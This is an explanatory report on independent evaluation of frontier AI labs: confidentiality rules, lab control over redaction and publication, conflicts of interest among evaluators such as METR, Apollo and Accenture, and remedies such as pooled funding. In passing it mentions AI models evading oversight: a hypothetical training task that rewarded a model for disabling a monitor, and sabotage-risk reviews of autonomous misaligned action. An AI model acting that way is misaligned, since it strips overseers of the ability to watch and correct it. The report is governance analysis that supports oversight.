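METR has published an unusually detailed account of its precautions, *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026), which sets out six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, including which lab made it, what it can do and when they will test it. They give the model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and call its developer the "playful-panda lab" even when everyone in the conversation knows which company it is. Only the people evaluating a model can prompt it or read its answers, and they work in a separate, secret copy of METR's software.

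Other rules deal with ordinary carelessness. Labels on documents and Slack channels show how confidential they are, so staff don't have to remember. New employees practise answering sensitive questions in mock conversations. METR warns its staff about calendar entries that appear on the screens outside meeting rooms, and about betting on public prediction markets when they may have inside knowledge. Employees may use only public information when they comment on a lab. METR also keeps a log of slips and near misses to learn from.

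Similarly, Apollo Research makes every new project secret by default, and anyone who wants to share the work more widely has to justify doing so.

These rules probably work well against accidents, which METR says are their main target, but they can't make a researcher forget what they learned on an earlier project. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest vetting staff, limiting what evaluators can take off site and writing a cooling-off period into their contracts. According to Reuters, the labs and evaluators have also discussed having lab employees watch embedded teams, and barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

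Both measures that Reuters describes would have drawbacks. An employee with doubts about a project is less likely to voice them while a colleague is watching. A ban on working at more than one lab at a time would make scarce staff even less available. If each of the four labs in METR's risk report wanted a team as large as the one at Anthropic, METR would need 24 people, none of whom could help at another lab.

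Anthropic's decision to withhold its model architecture from evaluators is the most secure barrier, because they can't leak what they have never seen. Anthropic withholds it because evaluators may also work for other companies. Experience with several labs makes an evaluator more useful to each of them, but it can also give each lab a reason to show the evaluator less.

### When a barrier blocks a warning

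The barriers that protect one client's secrets can also prevent another client from learning about a danger. Suppose a METR researcher at Anthropic discovers that a common type of monitor misses a certain kind of misbehaviour, and OpenAI uses the same type. The researcher's colleagues at OpenAI would want to know immediately. But METR puts internal incidents in its most sensitive category, and Anthropic's terms keep the team's work even from METR staff on other Anthropic projects. The researcher might have to wait for Anthropic's permission to warn them while OpenAI kept using the faulty monitor.

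In July 2026, the fault was in Irregular's own test environment, so Irregular could warn its other clients without revealing how Anthropic's models or systems worked. If the fault had been in software Anthropic had built, a warning to OpenAI could have disclosed confidential information about Anthropic.

A testing firm can get round the problem by publishing its findings. OpenAI could read METR's March report on Anthropic's monitors about seven months before METR published its review of OpenAI's monitors. But publication takes time, and a public description of an unrepaired weakness may help attackers. It would be faster if labs' contracts allowed a firm to tell its other clients about a serious fault without naming the lab where it found it. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum said that rules for sharing findings without exposing commercial secrets were still unfinished.

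A firm that warns clients about a fault at another lab can still reveal which lab it means, even if it leaves out the name. If the firm has four clients and warns three of them, each of the three has only three labs to consider, and may well know which one the firm has been testing that month. METR tells its staff not to confirm even that they lack access to something, because a listener can learn from what they rule out.

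## Who decides what evaluators and partners may disclose?

An evaluator that wants to publish its findings usually has to agree on terms with the lab it examined. In September 2026, Amodei said outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they worried that reports would reveal trade secrets. By 8 October, one person said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

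Both companies disputed this description. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published. OpenAI said it didn't want approval over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information.

### Approval and redaction

A lab with a right of approval can block an entire report, while a lab with only a right of redaction can remove passages but cannot stop the rest from being published.

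OpenAI's older contracts gave it the stronger right, because evaluators needed its written approval for any publication, according to excerpts it released in November 2025. OpenAI said it checked for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the contracts defined confidential information very broadly. The definition covered the evaluator's own work product, the outputs of any model still unreleased on the planned publication date, and the terms of the contract itself. If OpenAI had shelved a model because it behaved badly, an evaluator would have needed permission to describe that behavior publicly, and also to reveal the clause that required permission. OpenAI did approve reports by METR, Apollo and Irregular.

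The table compares that practice with the terms of autumn 2026. Reuters and UA.News reported Anthropic's terms, and Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's account of its own terms.

| Arrangement | Can the lab block publication? | What can the lab remove? | How can the evaluator object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lowest tier (SecureBio) | Yes | Potentially anything, since it has to approve the text | No reported right to object in public |
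| Anthropic, middle tier | No | Redacted passages; the reports list no categories | It can challenge redactions in public |
| Anthropic, top tier (METR) | No | Customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture | It can describe the kind of information removed and dispute the reasons |
| OpenAI, Apollo Research | Not Apollo's conclusions in general, but it can keep out unconfirmed information from employees | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion | It can explain how the removals affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them |
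| OpenAI, earlier practice | Yes | Confidential information and factual errors | No such right in the published excerpts |

Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. This lets it block a report that is accurate and harmless but embarrassing. A new evaluator may well fail to recognise a sensitive detail, but Anthropic could redact that detail without blocking the report.

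Disclosure terms can also differ within one lab's programme. The public knows least about the models that OpenAI uses only internally, and Mowshowitz notes that Transluce, unlike an evaluator of released models, will not be able to publish results about them.

### Hiding the evidence but not the conclusion

METR's terms at Anthropic allow redactions only on certain subjects, which do not include unfavourable findings. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* adds that only certain details of the architecture can be redacted.

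Anthropic had broader power to redact in at least one case. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which appeared three weeks after Anthropic announced these terms, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the review's findings depended heavily on what was missing. METR may have agreed to the wider wording before October. The narrower terms might not allow Anthropic to remove evidence about how much AI speeds up a lab's research, because such evidence need not be customer data, legal advice or a description of a model's architecture.

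Under Apollo's terms with OpenAI, the company may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI made a similar commitment about the material it shows Apollo.

A rule about a lab's motives for withholding information is hard to enforce. Suppose Apollo concludes that one training task rewarded a model for disabling a monitor. The details of the task would be both embarrassing and commercially sensitive, so OpenAI could cite confidentiality in good faith and readers would still lose the evidence. Apollo could publish its conclusion and explain how much the missing details weaken the public case for it.

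### What Apollo can do with an employee's remark

Apollo also can't publish information from its conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI confirms it in a formal attestation or Apollo establishes it independently.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week in August. If Apollo has the monitoring records, it can look for the gap and report it. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI to attest to the claim. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but may not include the claim itself in the report.

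Asking the lab to attest to what its engineers say is sensible because engineers misremember things, repeat rumours and know only part of a large system. Journalists look for a second source for the same reason, but they don't need it to be the organisation they are investigating. A request for attestation may also expose the person who talked. OpenAI approves the researchers Apollo can speak to, and if only three of them work on a particular monitor, OpenAI could narrow the source of a question about that monitor to those three.

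### How much a reader learns about secret evidence

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports or sections of them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) contains the fullest account of how secret evidence affected a judgement.

Anthropic had argued in a report that Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous misaligned actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR saw the unredacted report, an internal critique by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team and sample data from earlier alignment tests. It also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" to confirm the assumptions behind its judgement, then asked follow-up questions, such as how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had blown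 the whistle about the report. METR published the checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers to it.

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions in the report. METR considered what the redactions covered, whether the stated reasons for them were sound, whether they struck a fair balance with the public's interest, and whether anything redacted mattered to its disagreements with the report. The redactions were small, and Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred. They hid technical details of how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and how far its internal research had progressed. METR accepted Anthropic's two reasons for the redactions, the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity.

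Only one group of redactions was material to METR's assessment. It concerned how much more capable Opus 4 was than Claude Sonnet 3.7, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the growth in effective compute, which is the computing power a developer would need to reach the same performance with fixed algorithms. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise the redacted information, and the public report now mentions that METR received the estimate.

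Readers of the two documents therefore know where text is missing, what it is about and which missing figure supports the conclusion. They also know that METR saw the figure and agreed that the risk was low, but outsiders cannot check whether METR interpreted the figure correctly.

Reviewing a report before publication also hides some of the lab's mistakes, because the lab corrects them. The final version of METR's review listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues, and METR disclosed in a footnote that an earlier version had listed 6 and 17. METR (2026) went further with Anthropic's report of February 2026 and published both its original review and an updated one. Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests. It found the report's own evidence inadequate.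 Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as negative. The updated review covered the corrections METR expected Anthropic to make, and METR told readers to refer to the original.

A lab that writes its own report can omit evidence from the start, without leaving a redaction for readers to notice. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the February report contained no specific redactions, although METR had used non-public material in its review.

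A veto is even harder to detect, because the public never sees a vetoed review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments. That is good evidence about this review, but not about how often labs use such a right.

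In its November review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

### What evaluators leave out themselves

No company could veto METR's joint report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but each could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the release of its non-public information. Readers therefore cannot tell whether another company joined and withdrew. The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned these changes only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

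METR openly described how it had used its discretion. Because it depends on good working relationships with the labs, it set a relatively high bar for contesting a redaction. It sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, as any careful author might. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. That was a greater loss to readers, because a customer or regulator would want to know which lab monitors its models worst.

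The report on the Hugging Face attack went through a similar process. METR wrote it with Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, and OpenAI redacted non-public information from it. The two groups also edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that their drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by a worry that a harsh report might deter developers from calling in outsiders after the next serious incident.

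In a public letter, more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have called for independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. Independent control would address redactions and vetoes, but it would do less to prevent evaluators from softening their own reports.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees have less freedom than evaluators to tell outsiders what they know. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

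OpenAI accused three safety researchers it fired of mishandling sensitive information. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with the matter said the alleged offence was sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

Two of the three say OpenAI gave their contact with outsiders as the reason for firing them. In posts reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was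 speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, and he denies ever sharing any.

Neither Korbak nor Balesni believes the explanation he says he received. Korbak thinks OpenAI fired him because he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

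OpenAI replied on 9 October with a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* prints in full. The statement refers to a breach of trust that went beyond what the three researchers had described in an open letter, but does not specify what they had done. OpenAI said it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns and had never dismissed anyone for that. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

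Nobody has published the messages or documents in dispute. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the three shared anything confidential, whether OpenAI's procedures allowed it, or whether the company would have been more lenient with a less critical employee. Both sides' accounts do suggest that contact with an outside safety organisation played some part.

Whatever protection whistleblower law gives other employees, they don't know which message broke a rule, so they can't be sure of avoiding a similar one. Korbak says OpenAI didn't tell even him. When OpenAI announced its agreements with assessors in November, all three former employees criticised the terms, arguing that they made it easy for the company to hide what it wanted to.

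### When Mythos users could not warn others

A company that uses a restricted model to search software for flaws may find some that also put others at risk. Until May 2026, users of Claude Mythos Preview were not free to share such findings with those affected. Anthropic then changed its rules to allow it.

The bar on disclosure mattered because many companies run the same software. Suppose a bank with access to Mythos found a flaw in a payment program that hundreds of other banks also used. It could protect its own systems while the others remained unknowingly exposed. The few organisations with the model found so many serious flaws that some probably threatened outsiders. Anthropic had reason for caution because each additional person who knows about an unrepaired flaw might leak it. But a useful warning could simply tell the other banks which program to disconnect or update, without giving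 them a working attack.

### When secrecy is justified

Secrecy is most clearly justified for flaws that have not been fixed. Once most users have installed a fix, publishing the flaw does little harm and helps other developers avoid the same mistake. Secrecy about dangerous abilities may need to last longer, but it needs to cover only the details. For example, an evaluator can report that a model helped novices past a difficult step in making a pathogen without identifying the step.

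Victims also have a claim to privacy. An organisation whose systems a model entered may not want to be named in a report, and its customers certainly don't want their data there. A report can leave out both and still describe the incident. In a separate project, Anthropic let METR and research groups at Stanford and Oxford analyse roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude through a tool that protected users' privacy, and it released the aggregate data. Anthropic could review the researchers' work only for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy.

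Trade secrets are a much harder case, because the facts that would help a competitor are often the same facts that support a claim about risk. If a lab argues that its new model is only slightly more capable than the last one, the growth in effective compute is good evidence for or against that. Competitors could also use it to see how fast the lab is progressing. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold this figure in 2025, and a lab that expected such secrets to be disclosed would probably show evaluators less. But the lab itself decides whether disclosure would harm it commercially, and the published terms mention no neutral party that could settle a dispute.

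All of this supports a right to redact far better than a right to approve. METR's finding that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate did not help attackers, expose victims or reveal anything to competitors about how to train a model, but a lab with a right to approve could still have suppressed it.

Redactions could also expire. In one of OpenAI's contract excerpts, confidentiality ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay protected while they remain secret. That exception would probably cover most of what Anthropic removed from METR's reviews. Labs could still agree to reconsider each redaction after a fixed period, since details of how a company trained a model in 2025 are worth much less to a competitor once several better models have replaced it.

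## Do payment and business ties bias evaluators?

A lab that has no right to approve a report may still influence it, because an evaluator that needs the lab's money or goodwill can soften its findings before the lab reads them. The evaluator can do this without lying, through its choices about which dangers to test for, how rigorously to test the model, whether to investigate an odd result further, and which accurate statements to include in the summary.

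### Five ties and what they can change

Fees from the lab are the most obvious tie. A contract can forbid payment that depends on the result, as OpenAI's do, but it can't guarantee renewal. Suppose a firm earns $2 million a year from a lab, and a harsh report would cut its chance of renewal from 90% to 60%. The report would cost the firm $600,000 in expected income the following year, without anyone breaking the contract. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues warn in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that third parties that depend on continued demand from labs have a reason to produce favourable assessments. The safest way to do that is probably to leave out a test that might embarrass the client, rather than run a weak one that readers could criticise, since they won't notice the omission.

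When an evaluator's firm does other business with the lab, it has more money at stake, much of it earned by colleagues who have nothing to do with the tests. Those colleagues may press the evaluators to delay a report until a sale has gone through, or the evaluators may choose milder wording without any pressure. The classic case is Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. In 2000 it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and about $27 million for other work. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, argue that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it didn't want to upset a valuable client.

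An investor who owns part of a lab and also funds its evaluator can lose money on the lab when the evaluator publishes bad findings about it. Sequoia Capital co-led Irregular's 2025 funding round and has also invested in OpenAI, one of Irregular's clients. Such an investor is unlikely to interfere with a single test, but it has more influence through deciding which evaluators get the money to grow, and so which questions get studied.

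Personal and career links mostly affect how evaluators interpret evidence. When a transcript could show either a harmless mistake or something worse, evaluators may accept the innocent explanation more readily from a friend, or from a company where they hope to work. Former lab employees may still own shares in the lab, which Koivula and Tlaie say they usually can't sell for some time. Someone who left a lab angrily may instead judge it too harshly.

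Evaluators that take no fee still depend on the lab for access to its next model. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before release, but that SecureBio got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and disclosed the short deadline. If it had refused the terms, it would not have tested the model at all. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

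### The conditions in the September letter

On 18 September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations put their names to the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a public letter about the labs' new plans. It says an embedded evaluator should meet at least three conditions:

1. No frontier lab owns or governs it.
2. It has no other significant commercial business with frontier labs.
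3. It accepts no payment or other reward that depends on its findings.

The letter also calls for evaluators to disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest, and for funding that is reliable even after an unflattering report. It doesn't forbid a fixed fee from the lab. The three conditions don't cover shared investors, friendships or the need for access, so an evaluator could meet all of them and still have good reasons to be lenient with the lab.

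The table applies them to five evaluators. Unlike embedded evaluators, Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute don't place staff inside the labs, but the same conflicts could affect their work.

| Evaluator | No lab owns or governs it | No other significant business with labs | No payment that depends on findings | Other ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Apparently met; full list of shareholders unknown | Unclear; it also helps labs protect their models, and any fees for this are unknown | Met under OpenAI's published terms; unknown at other labs | Few large clients; an investor in common with OpenAI |
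| Accenture | Met | Not met; it sells services built on Claude and works with OpenAI | Unknown | Anthropic pays for the evaluation |
| METR | Met | Apparently met | Met; it takes no payment from labs | Free use of models, need for access, personal links |
| Apollo Research | Apparently met; full list of owners unknown | Unknown; it offers a monitoring product, but it is unclear whether labs buy it | Unknown for its current work inside OpenAI | Need for access |
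| UK AI Security Institute | Met; it is part of the government | Apparently met | Apparently met; public money funds it | Need for access; staff who came from labs |

Only Accenture clearly fails a condition, though Apollo is harder to judge. The website that hosts Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also advertises Watcher, Apollo's monitoring product. If a lab bought Watcher, Apollo would be doing business with a company it might assess. Even without a sale, Apollo may have to judge a lab's monitors while offering an alternative to them.

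A government institute avoids most financial conflicts of interest but not personal ones. Geoffrey Irving, who became the UK institute's chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind and previously worked at OpenAI.

Several of the letter's supporters work for evaluators, including METR, Transluce and SecureBio, so they have an interest in a rule that would exclude large consultancies and leave more of the work to organisations like theirs. That doesn't make it a bad rule. After Enron, the United States similarly banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

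### Accenture's two relationships with Anthropic

Anthropic announced its evaluation partnership with Accenture on the day the letter appeared. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic says the money will build capacity in embedded evaluation, while Accenture refers to investment "in AI safety", which could include much more. In their announcements, neither company says how much of Anthropic's investment will go to Accenture.

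Even if Accenture received all of the money, that would average $200 million a year, about 0.3% of the firm's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Accenture could easily afford to lose the contract, which is an advantage over a small firm that relies on a few labs. But Faculty, the Accenture business that does the evaluating, may depend on it much more.

Accenture also profits when companies adopt Claude. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* dates this commercial partnership to December 2025 and contrasts it with the letter's second condition. According to Anthropic, the two companies set up a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Tens of thousands of Accenture's developers would use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in what Amodei called the company's largest deployment so far. The companies also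 agreed to develop products together for banks, healthcare and government. Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI the same month.

Suppose Faculty found that Claude often leaves security holes in code it writes for banks, while other parts of Accenture were selling banks that service. Accenture would want to know, because its clients would blame it as well as Anthropic. It would have less reason to want the public to know, at least until Anthropic had fixed the problem. Accenture therefore probably has a stronger commercial interest in careful testing than in candid reporting. Its partnership with OpenAI makes it less dependent on Anthropic, but also gives it a broader interest in companies continuing to buy frontier AI.

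Accenture could reduce the conflict by keeping the people who manage the Anthropic account away from decisions about Faculty's reports. NPR found that the companies' press releases didn't acknowledge or address the potential conflict. Accenture referred NPR to those press releases, and Anthropic didn't respond. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that independence and transparency are critical to evaluators' work. Warner is also chief technology officer of Accenture, which sells Claude.

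Anthropic says it is paying Accenture directly because the work is important and urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* adds that Anthropic had proposed this in its Advanced AI Framework in June. The partnership isn't exclusive, so Anthropic can bring in other evaluators and Accenture can work for other labs.

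Paying evaluators from a pool would resolve the conflict created by the fee, but Accenture would still be selling Claude. Under Anthropic's own criteria for independence, published in October, an evaluator shouldn't hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may be large enough not to depend on Anthropic financially, but it fails the letter's stricter condition on other business.

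### METR and its donors

METR takes no payment from the labs, and OpenAI did not pay for METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. CNBC (2026) reports that in August METR announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. That is a lot of money for an organisation with fewer than 50 full-time staff. METR could probably survive a dispute with any one donor, but the money can't replace access to unreleased models.

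METR's listed donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, pooled philanthropic funds and the UK AI Security Institute, which is itself an evaluator. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR can't accept donations made or directed by frontier lab employees, but it does accept large amounts of free model use from the labs.

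David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to AFP. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. This addresses direct payment but only part of Sacks's criticism, because investors aren't necessarily executives, and METR's ban on donations from lab employees, as worded on its website, doesn't mention outside shareholders.

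Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes a more detailed accusation by the Substack author Kevin Bass. Bass claims that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund two philanthropic organisations, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, and that these support METR. Forbes estimated that Moskovitz and his wife could have donated as much as 0.8% of Anthropic, which would be worth more than $7 billion at the company's May valuation. Moskovitz said the shares were entirely in his foundation and brought him no personal benefit. Coefficient Giving's chief executive said the shares had not gone to his organisation. Protos had not verified Bass's claim.

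Even if Bass has traced the money correctly, the motive he suggests is fairly weak. A foundation that owns Anthropic shares can give more away when the company does well, but METR's staff don't get richer, and a donor who worries about AI catastrophes presumably wants to hear about dangerous models. The personal links seem more important. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and that her staff includes former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Several major donors have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on AI risk research. People with similar backgrounds may overlook the same things even if none of them has anything to gain.

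In a report cited by NPR, METR disclosed that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts lab staff, and that some people directly involved in the evaluation had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. It also acknowledged that free computing power and work with unreleased models give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship" with the labs. METR has since introduced a policy of weighing a person's skills against their potential bias.

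METR's policy asks staff to consider whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment materially less if every potential conflict were published in full. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, applies this test to the whole field and doubts that the field passes. He describes how billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities create evaluators, and staff move between all of them. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy before co-founding the evaluator Guidelight. Bak-Coleman is mainly concerned with whether the public can trust such a structure, and he doesn't show that any particular finding was wrong.

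Banning evaluators with past ties would remove much of the expertise. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked in nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that experts' careers will probably have crossed with those of the people they assess. Keeping evaluators off assessments that involve close friends or a recent employer would be more practical. Readers could also judge the risk better if each evaluator disclosed any such ties in the report, without naming the friends.

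### What evidence of bias exists?

No published study seems to have measured whether payment or access changes AI evaluators' findings. To measure this, researchers would need to compare an evaluator's results with the truth, or with results from an evaluator without the same tie. Labs seldom give two evaluators the same unreleased model on the same terms, and they often change the model before release.

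METR and Redwood Research admitted that the need for future access affected how they presented their report on the Hugging Face attack. This is the most direct evidence of bias, but there is no evidence that the need for access reversed a finding.

Evaluators have also criticised the labs they depend on. METR got more access after criticising Anthropic's evidence, but in at least three reviews it still agreed with the company that the risk was low. The reviews alone can't show whether the risk really was low or METR was too timid to disagree.

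Labs can also get biased results from honest evaluators by choosing among them. Suppose three firms would estimate a model's success rate at hacking tasks as 40%, 50% and 60%, because they build their tests differently. A lab that knows their past work can hire the first firm and get a reassuring result without pressuring the firm, so an investigation of the firm would find no misconduct.

Research in other fields also suggests that funding can bias evaluators. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) compared studies of drugs and medical devices by source of funding. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were about 27% more likely to report that the product worked and about 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Koivula and Tlaie say research on financial auditing has found a similar bias towards management.

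AI evaluators may also have reasons to exaggerate. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht argues that alarming results about a model's abilities attract attention from journalists and social media, and that labs can benefit too, because a model that is dangerously good at hacking also sounds impressive. He adds that many evaluators share donors with the policy groups that campaign for more evaluation. The direction of any bias may therefore depend on the question. An evaluator might emphasise what a model can do, which helps the lab's marketing, and be more cautious about saying the lab has failed to control it.

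### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on changing such incentives comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state requires certain polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the environmental regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the regulator to test what would happen if plants no longer chose or paid their auditors.

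Their experiment covered 473 plants and lasted two years. The researchers randomly selected 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- Plants no longer chose their auditors, who were assigned to them at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover proper measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements.
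- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the legal limit, which suggests they had chosen a convenient number. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing dishonest people. The plants also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the worst polluters.

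The study applies most directly to commissioned tests, in which a lab chooses and pays a firm that wants to be hired again. It is much less informative about METR, which takes no fee, because the experiment didn't test the effects of friendships or the need for future access.

The researchers changed several things at once, so they couldn't tell how much each one contributed. The repeat measurements may have been essential, since an auditor with a guaranteed fee and no fear of being caught could have skipped the work. Adopting the central pool for AI evaluation without the checks might not bring the same improvement.

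Those checks were possible because a second engineer could measure the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit. Another firm could check hacking tests in a similar way by repeating a random sample of the runs, if the lab kept the exact version of the model and the testing firm kept its test environment. But a second measurement can't settle whether a model poses a "very low" risk of sabotage, because that judgement combines many pieces of uncertain evidence. The size of the Gujarat effect probably doesn't apply to AI evaluators either, since nobody has found them inventing results as those auditors apparently did.

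### Pooled funding

Koivula and Tlaie propose that the labs pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Each company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The largest companies invested between $19 billion and $100 billion in 2025, so each would have contributed roughly $10 million to $50 million that year. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. Evaluators would also need a protected way to report interference, and those working with a single company would have to rotate after a set period.

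A pool would weaken the link between a harsh report and the evaluator's next payment, but a voluntary pool would still depend on its contributors. If four labs contributed equally and one left over a harsh report, the whole field could lose 25% of its funding. Contributions would need to be compulsory, or at least fixed for several years, to remove that threat. The plan also suggests that the Frontier Model Forum provide the initial money. Because the Forum is the labs' own industry body, it would be hard to convince critics that the labs didn't control the pool.

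Philanthropy is another way to avoid fees. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) took no compensation for its audit of Google DeepMind and refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives. But Koivula and Tlaie consider donations too unpredictable to support the field at a larger scale. The study of system cards found that donations also come from a small group of funders, and a pool would concentrate the money further.

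### Letting someone else choose the evaluator

If a third party assigns the evaluator, the lab can't choose the one most likely to reassure it. In the three-firm example, random assignment would produce estimates averaging 50% over many tests, instead of 40% every time. Evaluators would also have less to gain from a reputation for leniency.

The main objection to random assignment is that the lab may know best whom to hire. Its staff know what is new about a model, which dangers worry them and which outsiders found real problems last time. A random draw could send a specialist in biological weapons to test a model's hacking ability. The pool of evaluators is also small. Andrew Freedman of the policy non-profit Fathom told NPR that the whole field consists of a few dozen organisations. Thurnherr and colleagues write that much of the expertise is in the private sector, which makes it hard for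 a government to do the work alone.

This is a good reason to let labs advise on the choice of evaluator, but not to let them make it. A public body could keep a list of qualified evaluators for each type of risk, ask the lab what the test should cover, and then draw a name from the relevant list. The lab could object for a stated reason, such as a security breach, and could still hire anyone for additional tests. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest a milder version, in which public bodies act as brokers between labs and evaluators.

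Choosing evaluators by random draw would stop a lab from always picking the same firm, even with only three firms on the list. The lab could still give an unwelcome evaluator too little time or too few documents, so the draw has to come with minimum terms of access. Random assignment would also force labs to admit firms that work for their competitors, and the labs would probably ask for stricter confidentiality in response.

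### Making insurers pay for mistakes

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that bills to license private evaluators would mostly let developers select and pay them, which would preserve the conflict of interest. It proposes mandatory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a danger has to pay when the harm occurs, so it has a financial reason to seek an accurate assessment. It could hire strict evaluators and charge careless labs higher premiums.

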